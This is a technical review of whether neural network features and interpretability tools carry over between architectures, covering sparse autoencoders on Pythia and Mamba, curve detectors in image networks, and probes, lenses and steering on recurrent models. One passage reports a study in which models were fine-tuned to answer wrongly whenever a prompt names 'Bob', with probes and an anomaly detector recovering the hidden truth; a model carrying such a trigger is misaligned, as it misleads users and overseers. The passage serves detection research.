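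When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and enough such words make it possible to recover the order of the months.

This derivation doesn't refer to attention or recurrence, so it is a good candidate explanation for why different architectures share features. But it doesn't guarantee that every network will learn them in a usable form. The LSTM without residual connections was trained on the same text as the Transformer and didn't learn readable remainders.

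### Matching features from learned dictionaries

Remainders and months are features that researchers decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, finds features without a list drawn up in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large dictionary of directions dᵢ:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training keeps most of the strengths fᵢ at zero for any one token, so each feature is active on relatively few tokens. Researchers can often see what those tokens have in common.

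To compare features between models, researchers run both models on the same text and correlate the features' strengths across tokens. They can't compare the features' directions directly, because each model has its own coordinates. If one feature has strengths 0, 0, 4, 0, 2 over five tokens and another has 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, their correlation is 1. If the second has 0, 0, 2, 0, 4, the correlation falls to 0.69, even though both features are active on the same two tokens.

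Wang and colleagues used this method on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and the 130-million-parameter Mamba model in which they traced induction. The two models had the same training data and tokenizer. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features for every layer of both. Then, over a million tokens, they looked for the Mamba feature in any layer that correlated most strongly with each Pythia feature. They repeated the search with three other partners for comparison:

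| Pythia features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs with random features | below 0.2 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model lowered the average best-match score from 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowered it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. For more than 60% of the features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. The averages fell in the same order in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where they were 0.878, 0.847 and 0.792. The comparison favours Mamba a little, because it has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidate matches.

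Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.291. Comparing only neurons would have made the models seem to have little in common.

A feature in one of Pythia's 12 layers also usually had its best match about the same fraction of the way through Mamba's 24 layers. Agreement was weaker between Pythia and RWKV, a recurrent language model that borrows from the transformer. It averaged 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction. Without a second RWKV model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the architecture.

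### What a missing match means

A feature without a match isn't necessarily unique to its model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a match only if their directions were close. Only 42% of the features matched in Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. SAEs of the type Wang and colleagues mainly used are more stable, but Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

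The correlation also depends on how simple a feature is. Wang and colleagues found that the best matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features often had the same theme but different strengths on particular examples, as in the pair with a correlation of 0.69. A low correlation could therefore mean a different feature or the same feature with a different emphasis, so Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture.

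In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report that 12,285 of 12,288 features in Mamba-130m align with a feature in the smaller Pythia-70m. They compared the models' middle layers on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, recording whether each feature was active on each token but not how strongly. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is, and counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its best score was above 0.35.

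This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. The highest score for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means that about 42% of the tokens that activate one don't activate the other. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing the scores and had no baseline from random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would pass by chance. SAE features should be active far less often than that, but the paper doesn't report how often these were.

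It is also odd that no feature matched closely, since more than a quarter of the Pythia features in Wang and colleagues' study had correlations above 0.95. The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches.

The three features that didn't pass all respond to formatting. One was active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. The third was active on slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters inside foreign words, while its closest partner in Pythia was active only on line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns. They acknowledge that the smaller dictionary could have the same effect, because each feature has to cover more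 when an SAE has fewer of them. Three features are too few to decide between these explanations, and the missing partners might have been in other layers of Pythia.

*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model, and the models jointly select which features are active on a token. This removes the need to match features after training, as well as the differences between separately trained dictionaries. But because the models share the selection by design, a shared feature is not independent evidence that they converged.

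### From matched features to matched algorithms

Some features that an SAE finds may not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. Most responded to only one or a few tokens. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can recover features of the text even if the network can't use them.

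*Quantifying Feature Space Universality*, however, found very low similarity between SAEs on a trained Pythia-70m and SAEs on a randomised copy, and higher similarity between different SAEs on the trained model. So the match between Pythia and Mamba probably doesn't come entirely from the text. But the best matches were single-token features, which random networks also produce. Matching Pythia with an untrained Mamba would show how much of the average of 0.681 depends on training. Wang and colleagues' baseline doesn't test this, because it uses random SAEs but keeps the trained model.

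The comparison in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was also small, with one model and about 40,000 tokens.

Even features that depend on training don't determine what a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for linear networks with two layers of weights. For example, two such networks can both store a and b in their hidden layer, while one outputs a + b and the other outputs a − b. Their features match perfectly, but they compute different functions. A third network could store a + b directly in its hidden layer and compute the same function as the first network with a different representation.

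Braun and colleagues also show that, among all the networks that compute a given function, those with the smallest weights arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from a rotation or reflection. Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights also constrains its representation. Shared features might therefore partly reflect a common pressure towards small or robust weights. However, two networks can have the same hidden representation and compute different functions, even with the smallest weights. For example, one might output a and b, and the other might output them in the opposite order.

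Language models may also compute the same feature in different ways. In one of the pairs that Wang and colleagues matched between Pythia and Mamba, both features respond to the phrase "more or less", with a correlation of 0.83. To recognise the phrase at its last word, Pythia has to use attention to retrieve information from the earlier words, whereas Mamba could use its four-token convolution. The two features would be active on the same tokens either way. Arora and colleagues found such a difference directly in associative recall, where attention and Mamba gave the same answers but stored the key's information at different positions.

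Correlations between activations can identify pairs of features to test, but they can't show whether the two models use or compute those features in the same way. A researcher could remove the matched feature from each model and check whether the same predictions change, which would show whether the models use it in the same way. Tracing which earlier tokens and components each feature depends on would show whether the models compute it in the same way.

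## Image networks: convolution compared with attention

Researchers have identified both the inputs that activate certain features in image networks and the weights that compute those features. The best-studied example is the curve detector, which Olah and colleagues reported in several convolutional networks in 2020. Comparable work on attention networks came several years later and is less complete.

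### Curve detectors in convolutional networks

A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curved lines and boundaries at a particular orientation. InceptionV1 was trained only to name the objects in photographs, but one of its early layers contains ten curve detectors, which together cover most orientations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested these neurons with drawings of curves. The most effective drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, while changes in colour made little difference.

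Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the neurons. Those with a clear or imperfect curve accounted for about 55% of the neuron's total activation. Many of the others contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but some of the weak responses may be errors.

Olah and colleagues could read from the weights how the network detects curves. A convolution's window is a small grid, here 5 × 5 positions. At each point along the curve, the weights are positive for earlier line and curve detectors that match the curve's orientation there, and negative for those with the opposite orientation.

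A row of three positions is enough to show the principle. Suppose an earlier layer detects rising, flat and falling lines. A neuron that detects arches could give them these weights:

| Earlier feature | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A bowl falls on the left, is flat in the middle and rises on the right, so it scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. A flat line across all three positions scores 1. If the neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, it responds to the arch but not to the bowl or the flat line. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and several of the same colleagues built a network by hand from ideas they had found in InceptionV1's weights. Its neurons responded to curves much as the trained ones did.

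High-low frequency detectors, a less obvious feature, respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in InceptionV1 and similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers split the detectors' incoming weights into two components. In each network they analysed, one component responded to fine texture and the other to smooth areas, and the weights placed the two on opposite sides. These networks therefore share a small circuit as well as a feature. But the evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how much the networks have in common overall.

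### What attention has to do to detect a curve

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. Its first step multiplies every patch by the same weights, which is a convolution with windows that don't overlap, so the network can detect a small curve inside one patch without using attention. But InceptionV1's detectors respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, which cross several patches.

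Attention needs information about where each line is to combine patches correctly. The arch and the bowl contain the same three lines in different places. If a head weights the left, middle and right patches equally, and its values depend only on the type of line, its output is the same for both shapes.

One solution is to use three heads, each attending to a different position relative to the current patch. Each head has its own weights for computing values, and these can serve the same function as one column in the table above. Imitating a 5 × 5 filter this way would take 25 heads. A transformer could also spread the computation over several layers. Either way, the heads need information about position, as they do in associative recall.

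### Circuits in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for curve detectors in a vision transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and labelled about 6,600 features by hand across three models. In the second layer of one model, they found curve detectors that each responded most strongly to one angle and together covered the full range of angles. They also found features for particular rows, columns and patches, which could supply the position information that attention needs.

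They then traced a feature for the upper half of a curve backwards through the network. Colour-contrast features contributed to a line detector, which contributed to a simple curve detector. Line and curve detectors then contributed to the final feature. The researchers describe this circuit as mechanistically similar to those in InceptionV1.

The similarity is only partial, because the method averages each feature over all the patches and bypasses the attention layers. It can show that line detectors contribute to a curve detector, but not where the lines have to be. In the three-position example, an arch detector and a bowl detector would both depend on the same line features, so the method couldn't tell their circuits apart. It also doesn't show whether attention uses separate heads for separate positions or handles them in some other way.

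Another feature in the study detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the patch grid and aren't split between patches. This suggests that early layers do much of their processing within patches. A convolution with overlapping windows has no grid of wide patches, so features with the same label can behave differently in the two kinds of network.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections between attention heads and feedforward layers that a vision transformer needs to recognise a class, such as zebras. For each photograph, they used a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background. To test a proposed circuit, they passed activations from the altered copy along every connection outside it and checked whether the model still recognised the object. Their circuits were up to ten times smaller than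 those from earlier methods. Such a circuit shows which components pass on the necessary information, but not what each one computes.

No published work appears to have traced how a convolutional network and a vision transformer each perform the same image task, from pixels to answer. Most studies instead compare the two networks' features or whole representations, which can match even when the algorithms differ.

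### One curve feature or many

Even for curves, it is unclear what counts as one feature. InceptionV1's ten curve-detecting neurons leave gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders find additional curve features that fill several of these gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the neurons and the additional features are fragments of a single feature. It uses a dictionary whose entries are groups of directions instead of single directions, and one group covers every orientation. As a curve rotates through 360°, the activations within this group trace a closed loop made up of several waves. One wave repeats every 180°, which explains why some neurons respond to two opposite orientations.

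Matching single features between networks could therefore understate how much they agree. Suppose one network has two curve features whose strengths are the cosines of the curve's angle relative to 0° and 90°, and another network has two that use 45° and 135°. The best correlation between a feature in one network and a feature in the other is only 0.71, even though a rotation turns one pair exactly into the other.

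### From simple to complex features

As expected, convolutional networks detect simple features first, because their early neurons can respond only to small parts of the image. A vision transformer can use the whole image from the first layer. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, tested whether it still starts with simple features. They cite a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues, which found that representations are more uniform across the layers of vision transformers than across those of convolutional networks. That study measured how similar the layers were but did not identify which concepts they contained.

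Dorszewski and colleagues automatically labelled neurons in four vision transformers, giving each neuron the word that best fit the images that activated it most. The models had the same design but were trained differently. Colours were the main category of label in the first layer, while objects, plants and animals dominated in later ones. In one model, 19 first-layer neurons were labelled "green". Early layers each had fewer than 100 different labels, and late layers had about twice as many.

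The labels are approximate. In an earlier user study of the method, only about 55% to 80% of its descriptions fitted their neurons. But the trend is clear in all four models, so a network doesn't need small windows to learn simple features first. This is compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that a transformer's layers are similar to one another, because a transformer can carry early features forward in the residual stream while adding more specific ones.

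### Concepts shared by several transformers

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 concepts for three vision models. One had been trained to classify images, DINOv2 to learn from images without labels, and SigLIP to match images with text. At each training step, the method converts one model's activations into concept strengths, then uses those strengths to rebuild the activations of all three models.

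More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in each model. This alone doesn't show agreement, because a concept could be active on different patches in different models. When a concept was active on a patch in one model, it was active on that patch in both of the others about 27% to 34% of the time on average. For a core of around 100 concepts, it was 50% to 80%. Some concepts were active only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

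Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most widely shared, based on a correlation of 0.63 between importance and sharing. Part of this correlation may arise because some concepts are active more often than others. These concepts have more chances to be active in all three models at once, and their higher average strength raises their importance scores.

Like *SharedSAE*, the method encourages sharing by design. Only 23% to 38% of the concepts, depending on the model, closely matched one from a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone. All three models are transformers, so the results show that training can produce different concepts within one family of architectures, but not whether convolutional networks share the concepts found here.

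### Which object dimensions recur

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, included both families. They compared 162 models, of which 99 were convolutional and 51 were transformers, on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of images was in the layer just before the output:

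Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here zᵢ is the model's vector for image i, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated the table of similarities S by WWᵀ, where W gives each image a score of zero or more on each of 50 dimensions. For example, suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.9 on an animal dimension and 0 on a food dimension, a photograph of a cat scores 0.8 and 0.1, and both score 0 on the rest. Their predicted similarity is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.72.

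Mahner and colleagues measured how universal a dimension is by pairing it with one dimension in every other model and averaging the chance-corrected agreement. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means a perfect match in every other model. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of the practical maximum.

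The researchers then tested what might explain a model's average score:

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64, all trained on the same classification task | no significant effect (p = 0.33) |
| Number of parameters | 162 | correlation of 0.08 |
| Classification accuracy | 101 | correlation of −0.04 |
| Amount of training data | 6 pairs | no significant effect |
| Training task | 23 convolutional networks of one design | strong effect (p < 0.001) |

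Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry or on low-level tasks such as removing noise.

The result for architecture is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem. Architecture explains an estimated 7% of the variation in universality, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 29%. The test also compares scores between families and doesn't measure whether models agree more within their own family. Suppose convolutional networks agreed perfectly with one another but shared nothing with any other model, and the same was true of transformers. A convolutional network would then score 98/161, or 0.61, and a transformer 50/161, or 0.31. The data show no such gap, so complete separation is unlikely. But the test could miss a weaker tendency for models to agree within their family, especially if transformers agree with one another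 more closely than convolutional networks do. Comparing matches within and between the families would test this directly.

The content of a dimension predicted its universality much better than the model's architecture did. People who looked at the top images for each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food. Models with higher average universality scores also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world more than the design of any particular model.

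### Agreement about categories and agreement about images

Shared categories alone can raise a similarity score, as *Dogs aren't Cars* found for CKA. It reports that the models with the highest CKA were those with the lowest capacity, not those of any particular architecture. It attributes this to small models lacking the capacity for representations of their own, so that they represent little besides the shared categories.

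A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose two small networks represent the same single feature, which separates dogs from cars. Their CKA is 1. Two larger networks also represent this feature, but each adds an equally strong feature unrelated to anything in the other network. Their CKA is 0.5, although they separate dogs from cars just as well. On pictures of dogs alone, the shared feature no longer varies, so the larger networks' CKA falls to 0.

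Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's size and its universality, which seems to conflict with the capacity explanation. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of capacity, and the two studies measured similarity differently. Unlike CKA, the universality score counts all 50 dimensions equally, however much each one varies.

The concern about categories also applies to Mahner and colleagues' study. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between categories and the rest was between images of the same kind of object. Category structure doesn't explain everything they found, since universality still predicted brain activity and human judgments after they controlled for categories. But a high universality score is mainly evidence that models group objects alike, not that they recognise those objects by the same visual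 cues.

Those cues may differ between architectures. *Dogs aren't Cars* connects the disagreement over dog breeds to earlier research on whether networks rely on texture or shape. Dorszewski and colleagues cite two studies in which vision transformers relied less on texture than convolutional networks did. A convolutional network might therefore recognise a poodle mainly by its curly coat, and a transformer mainly by its outline. Their representations could match closely across a broad set of photographs, but a poodle with a shaved coat might mislead only the convolutional network.

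## Which interpretability tools carry over to networks that are not transformers

Circuit analysis began with convolutional image networks such as InceptionV1, but researchers developed most of today's interpretability tools on transformer language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats which tools depend on the transformer's design as an open question. It reports that researchers have adapted several of them to Mamba and RWKV "with varying success". It is still unclear how a recurrent state stores and updates information, whether features overlap in it, and how to trace causes across its updates.

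These questions already affect models in use. *Who Asks, Who Answers* cites several hybrids besides the ones it studies, and Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe a newer one, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Released models that mix layer types include:

| Model | Layers used alongside softmax attention |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Granite 4.0 | Mamba-2 |
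| Kimi Linear and Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Jamba and Nemotron-H | versions of Mamba |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Mamba-2 |

### What each kind of tool needs

| Tools | What they need | What changes with a recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, lenses, steering vectors, SAEs | a vector to read or change, usually in the residual stream | researchers also have to read or change the state |
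| Analysis of attention heads | a table of weights between tokens | researchers have to calculate the table from the recurrence |
| Patching and circuit discovery | a way to replace activations | information has more routes between tokens |

The tools in the first row run on Mamba, RWKV and the hybrids with few changes, but the results mean something different. If a probe finds a name in a transformer's residual stream at an early token, later tokens can still attend to that token. In Mamba, the state may have lost the name by the time the model reaches those later tokens, and a probe at the early token wouldn't show the loss.

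For a linear recurrence such as Mamba's, researchers can calculate how much an earlier token s contributes to the output at token t by repeated substitution:

weight of s at t = Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ

These weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one, unlike softmax weights. A large weight on one token may reflect information from the token before it, because the short convolution has already mixed nearby tokens. An LSTM applies nonlinear functions between steps, so its output doesn't divide into separate contributions from each token.

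### The first tests on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first systematic test of transformer interpretability tools on modern recurrent language models. It covered three methods, all of which work on the residual stream.

The first was steering. They collected two-option questions about seven behaviours, such as whether the model would consent to a change in how it speaks. They averaged the model's activations over answers that showed a behaviour and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more or less likely. They compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Sycophancy hardly changed in either.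 Among larger models, RWKV-v5 responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently.

The difference between 0.15 and 0.2 is weak evidence that recurrence makes steering harder. The two figures come from different behaviours, each at its most responsive layer, and from only one model of each kind.

The second method was the tuned lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The simpler logit lens feeds that layer's residual stream directly into the model's output step. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and adds a constant, both trained separately for each layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly returned the input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this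 to Mamba using the same vectors for input and output tokens, so recurrence is probably not the cause.

Their third test asked whether probes can find the right answer inside a model trained to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and applied them to hard questions with Bob, where the right answer differed from the one the model had learned to give. A score of 0.5 means that the probe is guessing, and 1 means that it always ranks true answers above false ones:

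| Type of probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Whether a probe worked depended far more on the task than on the architecture, which the averages do not show. With ordinary logistic regression, the scores for judging sentiment were 0.97 in Mamba and 0.96 in BTLM, while those for squaring numbers were 0.50 and 0.48. Paulo and colleagues also built a detector that used the probes' outputs to flag the Bob prompts as unusual. It scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on Mamba, slightly worse than its 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

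### Steering and reading the state

Paulo and colleagues also applied the steering recipe to the recurrent state, a method they call state steering. State steering changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. The effect of steering the state and the residual stream together was slightly larger than that of steering either alone, but smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest this is because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

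A practical advantage of state steering is that a single edit can last. Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream at every token. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV's state only once, just before it replied to a request for a story about dogs. They added the difference between its state after an instruction to use French and its state after an instruction to write in English, and the model wrote the story in French. How long such an edit lasts depends on how quickly the state decays. If the state keeps 90% of its contents at each step, about 35% of the edit remains after ten tokens, compared with only 0.1% if it keeps half.

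Reading the state needs a different lens, because the state has a different size from the residual stream and the output step can't process it directly. Wang and Reid adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced for transformers. They measured how a small change in each entry of the state would alter the model's final activations, at the current token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J that translates a state s into the coordinates of the final layer:

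readout = output step applied to Js

They tested the lens on concepts that a model has to work out but that never appear in the prompt. To complete one prompt, the model had to identify the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In one of Mamba-2's middle layers, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words at every layer during the phrase "its northern border", then returned at the last token.

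The table shows how well each lens recovered such concepts in Mamba-2, where 1 would mean that the right word always came first in some layer:

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |

A researcher who used only the residual stream would therefore miss much of what Mamba-2 tracks. Using only the state can also miss information. In a question about birthstones, for example, the month "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the state's top 100.

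Changing these concepts was harder than reading them. With an improved steering method, Wang and Reid got a chosen word into Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. But when they replaced a hidden concept in a two-step question, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer. For example, changing Brazil to Mexico in a question about language should produce "Spanish", not "Mexico". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the state and the residual stream together gave it in none.

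Hybrids are a further complication because their attention layers also store keys and values for earlier tokens. Wang and Reid's lenses for a Nemotron 3.5 model covered the residual stream and the recurrent state but not these keys and values. Raw states can also be hard to probe. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that ten sentences on unrelated topics gave Mamba states whose first eight entries differed only in the fourth decimal place. A probe that penalises large weights could miss such small differences unless the researcher rescales the state first.

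### A dictionary for what the model writes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem with shape. An ordinary SAE's dictionary entries are vectors, but Gated DeltaNet writes matrices to its state. Each matrix is the outer product of a value and a key, so every row is a multiple of the key. For example, the value (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) give the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). No single value and key could give the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE trained on the whole state could learn matrices like this last one, which a researcher couldn't substitute for a single write.

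Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, trained a dictionary whose entries all have the form of a single write. To test it on Qwen3.5-0.8B, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with the matching dictionary entry. At 92.4% of the positions tested, this kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did.

Deletion is an easy baseline to beat, and the special shape may not be necessary. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the state and converted its entries to the nearest matrix of the right form. In one Qwen layer, the converted entries did as well as the specially shaped ones, at 91.4% compared with 91.3%. In Mamba-2, the specially shaped entries did better, at 82.9% compared with 76.3%. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, however, the method was no better than deletion, winning at only 48% of positions.

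### Finding a circuit in Mamba

Patching needs only a way to replace activations, so it should depend least on the architecture. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried patching on a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. The task was a harder version of naming the receiver in a sentence. If Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, the answer is Lucas. The model was right about 96% of the time.

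Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first looked for the layers that move the names between tokens. Mamba has two routes for this, the convolution and the recurrent state. Because the convolution feeds the state, replacing the convolution's input with activations from a prompt with different names blocks both routes. They blocked every layer this way, then restored layers one at a time, choosing the most helpful each time, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every final set included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always the first they restored.

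They then patched each position of layer 39's convolution separately. The layer took each name from the previous token, so the name entered the state one token late. The Mamba induction circuit in *Towards Universality* has the same delay, as do most of the small recall networks that Arora and colleagues traced.

Finally, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the vectors that carry each name into layer 39's state. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model's output favored the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the three names in the first sentence, but much less so between the first sentence and the second. Some earlier layer must therefore mark names that have already appeared, but they didn't find out how.

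They also adapted two automated methods, which treated the convolution's positions, the recurrent state and the route around them as separate components. The methods produced a reduced circuit that still answered 88% of new prompts correctly. But they only identify which connections matter, so much of the circuit remains unexplained. The result also can't show that recurrence leads to a different circuit, since even two transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia, use different circuits for a simpler version of the task.

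### Steering through a bottleneck

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, from February 2026, uses steering to improve a model's general performance rather than to change how it behaves. The researchers identified layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M as a bottleneck, where varied information has to pass through a small part of the model's weights. They multiplied 435 of the layer's 768 components by 5 and another 155 by 2, choosing these settings using text from the model's training data. After repeating the search in other models, they report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks.

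The evidence for this improvement is inconsistent. For Mamba, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, which can't both be correct on the same scale. The largest gain was on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Yet in a separate comparison on IFEval, steering layer 20 gave an accuracy of 72.5%, the same as no steering. Steering the neighbouring layers reduced accuracy, so layer 20 may just be the layer where steering does the least harm. The intervention also alters more than three quarters of the layer's components, so it is hard to see it as a precise repair of a narrow bottleneck.

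The researchers also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on long-context tests. They made seven changes at once, so the result doesn't show that removing the bottleneck caused the improvement.

### Methods, findings and trained artefacts

Interpretability methods, findings and trained artefacts can each transfer without the others. A method is a procedure that researchers can repeat on a new model, such as calculating a steering vector. A finding is a claim about what happens inside a network. A trained artefact, such as a probe, lens or dictionary, is a set of numbers fitted to one model's activations.

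Methods have transferred best so far. Probes, tuned lenses, steering vectors and patching all work on Mamba to some degree, as long as researchers choose suitable places to read and intervene. Researchers also have to make sure they read and change the same set of activations, because standard software doesn't guarantee this.

Findings transfer less predictably than tools do. Steering worked best in the middle layers of both transformers and recurrent models, and many SAE features in Pythia have close matches in Mamba. But the one-token delay appears in several Mamba circuits and not in the usual transformer version of induction, so someone looking for the transformer's circuit at the same positions in Mamba would have missed it.

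Trained artefacts usually have to be retrained for each model. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with a separate dictionary for every layer. These dictionaries describe the residual stream, so they don't directly cover the recurrent states of the Qwen3.5 models. Like other SAEs, Young's dictionary also depended on the random seed, and fewer than 1% of its entries closely matched between training runs.

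In a few cases, a component or tool from one model has worked in another. *Who Asks, Who Answers* moved a working block between hybrids, but only with newly fitted linear maps. Young applied a dictionary from Qwen3.5-0.8B to Qwen3.5-4B without retraining it. Strengthening the entries most active at the ends of sentences reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Young chose the strength after seeing the results, though the effect held after a statistical correction for this. An attempt to control capitalised words through another layer of the 4B model had no effect.

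### Designs that would break the tools

All the recurrent language models in these tests have a residual stream. The logit lens would not be justified in a network without one, because the intermediate layers might not use the same coordinates as the output. Researchers could still train probes and SAEs on each layer's activations. They could also add a steering vector, but without a residual stream's running sum, only the next layer would receive it directly.

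Some circuit discovery methods would also fail. They rely on each layer's input being the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. To change only what layer i sends to layer j, researchers calculate

new input to j = old input to j − output of i + altered output of i

When layers add their outputs together, researchers can change one layer's contribution to a later layer's input and leave the others as they are. If the input is 10 and layer i contributed 3 of it, changing that contribution to 1 gives an input of 8. If the layers didn't add their outputs, the input wouldn't divide this way, and researchers would have to replace whole activations.

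Findings might not survive either. The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, for example, developed readable remainders only with residual connections.

Mixture-of-experts layers already make patching difficult. These layers send each token through a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues point out that changing an activation can also change which experts later layers choose, so it is hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of using different experts. Diffusion language models are also difficult to study because they fill in several positions at once, whereas many current methods measure an intervention by its effect on the next token.

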